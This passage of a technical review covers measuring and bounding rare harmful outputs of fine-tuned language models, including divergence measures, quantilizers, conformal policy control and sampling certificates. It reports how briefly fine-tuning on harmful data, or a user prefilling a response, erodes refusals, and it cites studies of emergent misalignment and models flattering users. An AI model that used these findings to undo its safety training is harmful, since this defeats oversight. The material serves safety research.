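The third row gives the rate when the prompt includes the trigger. In all six cases, a strong constraint on five tokens prevented most of the increase in harm, although the rest of the response could change much more freely. The location of the divergence can therefore matter more than its total. This defence works by preserving the opening refusal, so it does not protect a model whose user can write the start of the response.

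Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text. At token positions 20 to 100, this measure averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can be used to distinguish harmful from harmless text deep into an answer. The signal was clearest after the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model's internal state can therefore contain information about harm that its next-token probabilities do not show and that a divergence between output distributions would not detect.

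### Measurements of divergence and harm together

As Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its per-token divergence from the original model grew rapidly, mostly at the start of the response, and the harmful rate rose with it. They plotted the divergence for each token but did not give a total per response, so the last column gives the smallest total that the binary-event inequality allows.

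| Training steps | Harmful rate | Minimum divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 3.3 |

The actual divergence was probably larger, since fine-tuning also changes the style and wording of answers. Six steps were enough to produce a change that requires more than 3 nats of divergence, so a small number of updates is not evidence that a model has stayed close to the reference.

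Divergence was also associated with harm after training on data with no explicitly malicious content. *DataShield* (2026) ranked ordinary training examples by how much they were likely to damage safety, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 least risky. Models trained on the least risky examples stayed very close to the original on harmful requests, as measured by per-token KL. The association is partly a result of measuring divergence on harmful requests. If the original model refuses nearly all of them, a model that complies must diverge from it.

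The relationship is much weaker when the measure of change covers other prompts or the model's parameters. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's harmful rate to 23.4% but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%, although both became much better at summarising. Domingues and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in models trained on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good answers. A model can evidently learn a new task without becoming harmful, so a large divergence on that task is weak evidence of harm.

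Small changes are not necessarily safe either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked parameters during harmless fine-tuning and found that the loss of safety depended on the direction of the change as well as its size. Harm can even increase when the distribution of responses changes but the parameters do not. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on, and the share of unsafe final answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 31.7% to 40.8% when it reasoned first.

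Another kind of distance predicts which prompts narrow fine-tuning will affect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Rewriting training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content was the same.

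A developer could use this distance to choose where to measure divergence and test for harm, since an average over prompts can hide large changes on some of them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes this point about safety loss, which it measures by how much less likely a known safe answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model. An average loss of 0.05 nats could mean that 1% of prompts lost 5 nats each, which would cut the probability of a safe answer from 90% to 0.6% on those prompts.

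## Capping likelihood ratios and testing for harm directly

A developer who wants to limit a particular harm doesn't need the KL divergence. As shown earlier, a cap on the likelihood ratio limits the harm in proportion to its probability under the reference model. The developer then needs a way to enforce the cap and a test of how rare the harm is under the reference model.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

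Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one describing what a person would do. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction f. With f = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as f shrinks it gets closer to always picking the best action in that distribution. For a language model, this is the rewind-and-repeat policy described earlier, with an acceptance probability of f.

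The guarantee concerns costs that the reward leaves out. Let c(y) be the hidden cost of response y, and assume it is never negative. The quantilizer Q multiplies the probability of each top response by at most 1/f and gives the others zero probability, so

E_Q[c] = Σ_y Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ_y [π_ref(y)/f] · c(y) = E_ref[c]/f

The average value of c when sampling from the top 10% is therefore at most 10 times its average under the trusted distribution, and at most 100 times when sampling from the top 1%. If c is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, the inequality becomes q ≤ p/f.

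Taylor also proved that no other policy does better in this respect, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of the proof. If a policy's largest likelihood ratio is 1/f, the hidden cost might fall entirely on the response with that ratio, and the policy's expected cost would then be E_ref[c]/f, the same as the quantilizer's limit. The quantilizer also earns at least as much proxy reward as any such policy, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-scoring responses. For example, best-of-100 and a quantilizer with f = 1% both have a cap of 100, but the quantilizer's responses are on average at the 99.5th percentile of proxy reward, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

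The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose 1% of responses have a hidden cost of 99 and the rest have a hidden benefit of 1. The average cost is zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with f = 1% may return only the costly responses. Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, while plain imitation still has one. A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem, because harmless responses cannot cancel out harmful ones.

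Like every limit relative to a reference model, this one is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalise some failures but should rarely commit them themselves. This argument is more convincing for a careful human expert than for a model trained to imitate one.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten successive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely, so the guarantee barely limits harm that depends on the whole sequence. For the same reason, capping each token's likelihood ratio gives very little protection over a long response.

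Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing pinball. In all three, reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating every demonstration, a quantilizer with f = 1% did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the driving task and on pinball, the only task that met the theorem's assumption about hidden costs. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top demonstrations, and that training does not enforce a cap on the likelihood ratio.

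### Setting the cap from safe data

Taylor's theorem leaves the developer to choose f. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead let the developer state an acceptable rate of harm, α, and use data from a safe policy to find a suitable cap. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that give guarantees from a finite sample without a model of how the data arise. In its simplest form it has five steps:

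1. Collect n responses from a safe policy π₀ whose average rate of harm is at most α, and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Train an optimised policy π by any method.
3. For a threshold β, define the capped policy π_β(y|x) = min( π(y|x), β · π₀(y|x) ) / ψ, where ψ makes the probabilities sum to one.
4. Estimate the harm rate of π_β by weighting each labelled response by π_β/π₀. Include one imaginary harmful response with the largest possible weight, to stand for the next response, whose label is unknown.
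5. Start with a small β, which gives back the safe policy, and raise it until the estimate exceeds α. Deploy the last value that passed.

The direction of the search matters because a developer who estimated the harm rate at every β and kept the most aggressive β that passed would tend to pick one whose estimate was low by luck.

In the three-response example, let the reference model be the safe policy and the tilted policy at λ = 1 be the optimised one, and suppose the third response is harmful. The harm rate is 0.1% under the safe policy and 11.3% under the optimised one. If the developer accepts a harm rate of 1% and knows all the probabilities, the right threshold is β ≈ 9, and the capped policy returns the three responses with probabilities 0.762, 0.228 and 0.010. Dividing by ψ ≈ 0.90 raises every ratio, so the true cap is β/ψ ≈ 10, and the harmful response is 10 times as likely as under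 the safe policy.

The developer can generate responses without calculating ψ. One way is to draw a response from the optimised policy, accept it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π), and draw again if it is rejected. In the example, this method accepts every draw of the first two responses and about 8% of draws of the third.

The imaginary harmful response determines how much data the method needs. If none of the n labelled responses is harmful, the largest ratio that passes is roughly αn. With 1,000 responses and α = 1%, the largest ratio is about 10. For a ratio of 100 to pass at α = 0.01%, the method would need about a million responses.

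### What the policy-control guarantee covers

The theorem limits the expected harm rate of the deployed policy to

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

Here ε is the average proportional change in β when one calibration response replaces another. The extra term can easily be larger than α. For example, with α = 1% and ε = 5%, the limit is about 6%. Instability is also most likely when harm is rare, because a single harmful example can change the result a lot. In the calculation with 1,000 responses, one harmful response at the largest ratio would lower the permitted ratio from about 10 to about 5.

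The guarantee is an average over prompts, so the rate of harm can still be high on a few of them. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can lead to a policy whose rate of harm exceeds the target. Prinster and colleagues consider an average appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but less informative about a single response to a given prompt. The theorem also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, that the developer can calculate each response's probability under both policies, and that both policies give positive probability to the same responses. When the method runs for several rounds, the exact weights take too much computation, so the researchers approximate them.

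Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

- For medical questions, they removed doubtful claims from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo and measured the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below every target, and the filtered answers kept at least as many true claims as those from competing methods. This experiment used a related method that sets a confidence threshold for claims, so it does not test a cap on likelihood ratios.
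- In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to train on from three datasets, and an artificial rule made some records off-limits. The capped policy kept violations at the 20% target while reducing prediction error. In some cases its error was lower than without the cap.
- The third used a 14-million-parameter language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, in a simulation of biological design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon became infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share near the chosen level, and targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

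These results support the method for failures that happen often enough to appear in the calibration data. Targets of 20% or 60% are a very long way from one in a million. (A similarly named method by Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, addresses a different problem, deciding which people should receive a treatment that harms some of them.)

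### How many clean samples a certificate needs

The simplest test draws responses from a model and counts the harmful ones. If the true probability of harm is p, then N independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. After a test with no harmful responses, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with none harmful, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If one harmful response appears, the limit rises to about 4.7/N, so a limit of one in a million then takes about 4.7 million responses. The limit makes no assumption about the model, but it requires a fixed testing plan. A developer who repeats the test until no harmful response appears, or tests 20 models and keeps one that passes, no longer has 95% confidence in the limit.

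The limit applies to the distribution the responses were sampled from. If each response comes from a fresh prompt, the limit applies to the average over that mix of prompts. Establishing a separate one-in-a-million limit for each of 313 prompts would take about 940 million responses.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this test, which gives about 3.7/N when no harm is found. Its main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of harm for a single prompt. The method treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and searches for branches that lead to harm. The search favours partial responses that are likely and whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful answers. Once a partial response counts as harmful, so does every continuation, and the probability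 of reaching it is added to a running total. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it can never exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses harmful responses.

The table gives the largest lower bound for each prompt, along with the upper limit from ordinary sampling at the same settings. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens.

| Model and prompt | Lower bound from search | Upper limit from sampling |
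|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0.6 in a million | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 0.04 in a million | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.3 in a million | 10% |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses in these tests. The last row shows that the model fails a one-in-a-million standard for that prompt, given the study's settings and definition of harm. None of the lower bounds could show that a model passes, because a low figure may only mean that the search missed harmful responses. In the first three rows, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, so the bounds are rigorous for those words but only a rough guide to real danger.

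### Estimating rare harms with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short test can miss. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The first column below counts the requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next token. The second counts those that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

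| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling this heavily is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. They create this version by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. If π_s is the steered model and 1_H is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then

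p = E_{π_s}[ 1_H · π_ref(y|x)/π_s(y|x) ]

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response one time in a million and the steered model gives it 10% of the time. Each appearance counts as 0.00001 of a harmful response, so the average over the steered model's responses is one in a million. A few dozen draws from the steered model would very probably include the response.

The correction becomes erratic if the two models differ too much. The researchers therefore blend the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the amount of steering, the blend and the switching point to make the estimates as stable as possible. On most requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than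 ordinary sampling. They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction in samples was greatest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Importance sampling is unbiased, but it does not give an upper limit like 3/N. If the steered model almost never produces some kind of harm that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples also cannot check estimates far below one in 10,000, and some reported figures are below one in a billion.

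The estimates depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 0.93 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase, about 200,000 times as high. A certificate for one wording therefore may not hold for another with the same meaning.

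The researchers predict the worst case among new prompts from how risk varies across a sample. If a share s of prompts has a risk above some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.1% and 1,000 new prompts, that chance is 63%. Predictions based on 30% of the paraphrases closely matched the results on the other 70%. The split was random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had paraphrases in the smaller one, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests.

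### Combining a test with a cap

Suppose a developer draws three million responses from the reference model, none is harmful, and every likelihood ratio of the aligned policy is at most 100. With 95% confidence, the reference model's probability of harm, p, is at most one in a million, so the aligned policy's probability of harm, q, is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. The bound on q also holds with 95% confidence, because the cap is a property of the policy and adds no statistical uncertainty.

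Testing the aligned policy directly would give the same limit with only 30,000 clean responses, a hundredth as many. The combined certificate is worthwhile when many policies share a reference model, because one large test covers every policy within the cap, including those trained later and those the developer picks after comparing several. It requires fewer responses than separate tests once there are more than about 100 policies.

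The test prompts have to match the prompts that users will send. If the cap holds on every prompt, the aligned policy's average probability of harm is at most 100 times the reference model's average over the same mix of prompts. Like an average divergence, the certificate does not cover users who search for wordings that elicit harmful responses.

The harm judge also has to be reliable when harmful responses are very rare. If it misses half of all harmful responses at random, the true limit is twice the calculated one. A judge that never recognises a certain kind of harm is a more serious problem, because the test then provides no limit on that harm. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million responses, and people would have to review them all.

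Finally, the system has to enforce the cap when it generates responses. Best-of-100 satisfies the cap automatically. A quantilizer needs an accurate reward threshold, because the ratio doubles to 200 if only 0.5% of reference responses pass instead of the intended 1%. The developer has to account for ψ, which varies between prompts, when using the capped policy π_β. A simple alternative is to return a fresh reference response after a rejection instead of trying again, which keeps every ratio at or below β + 1.

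Ordinary reinforcement learning does not enforce a cap on likelihood ratios, and sampling cannot confirm one afterwards, because the response with the largest ratio may not appear in the sample.
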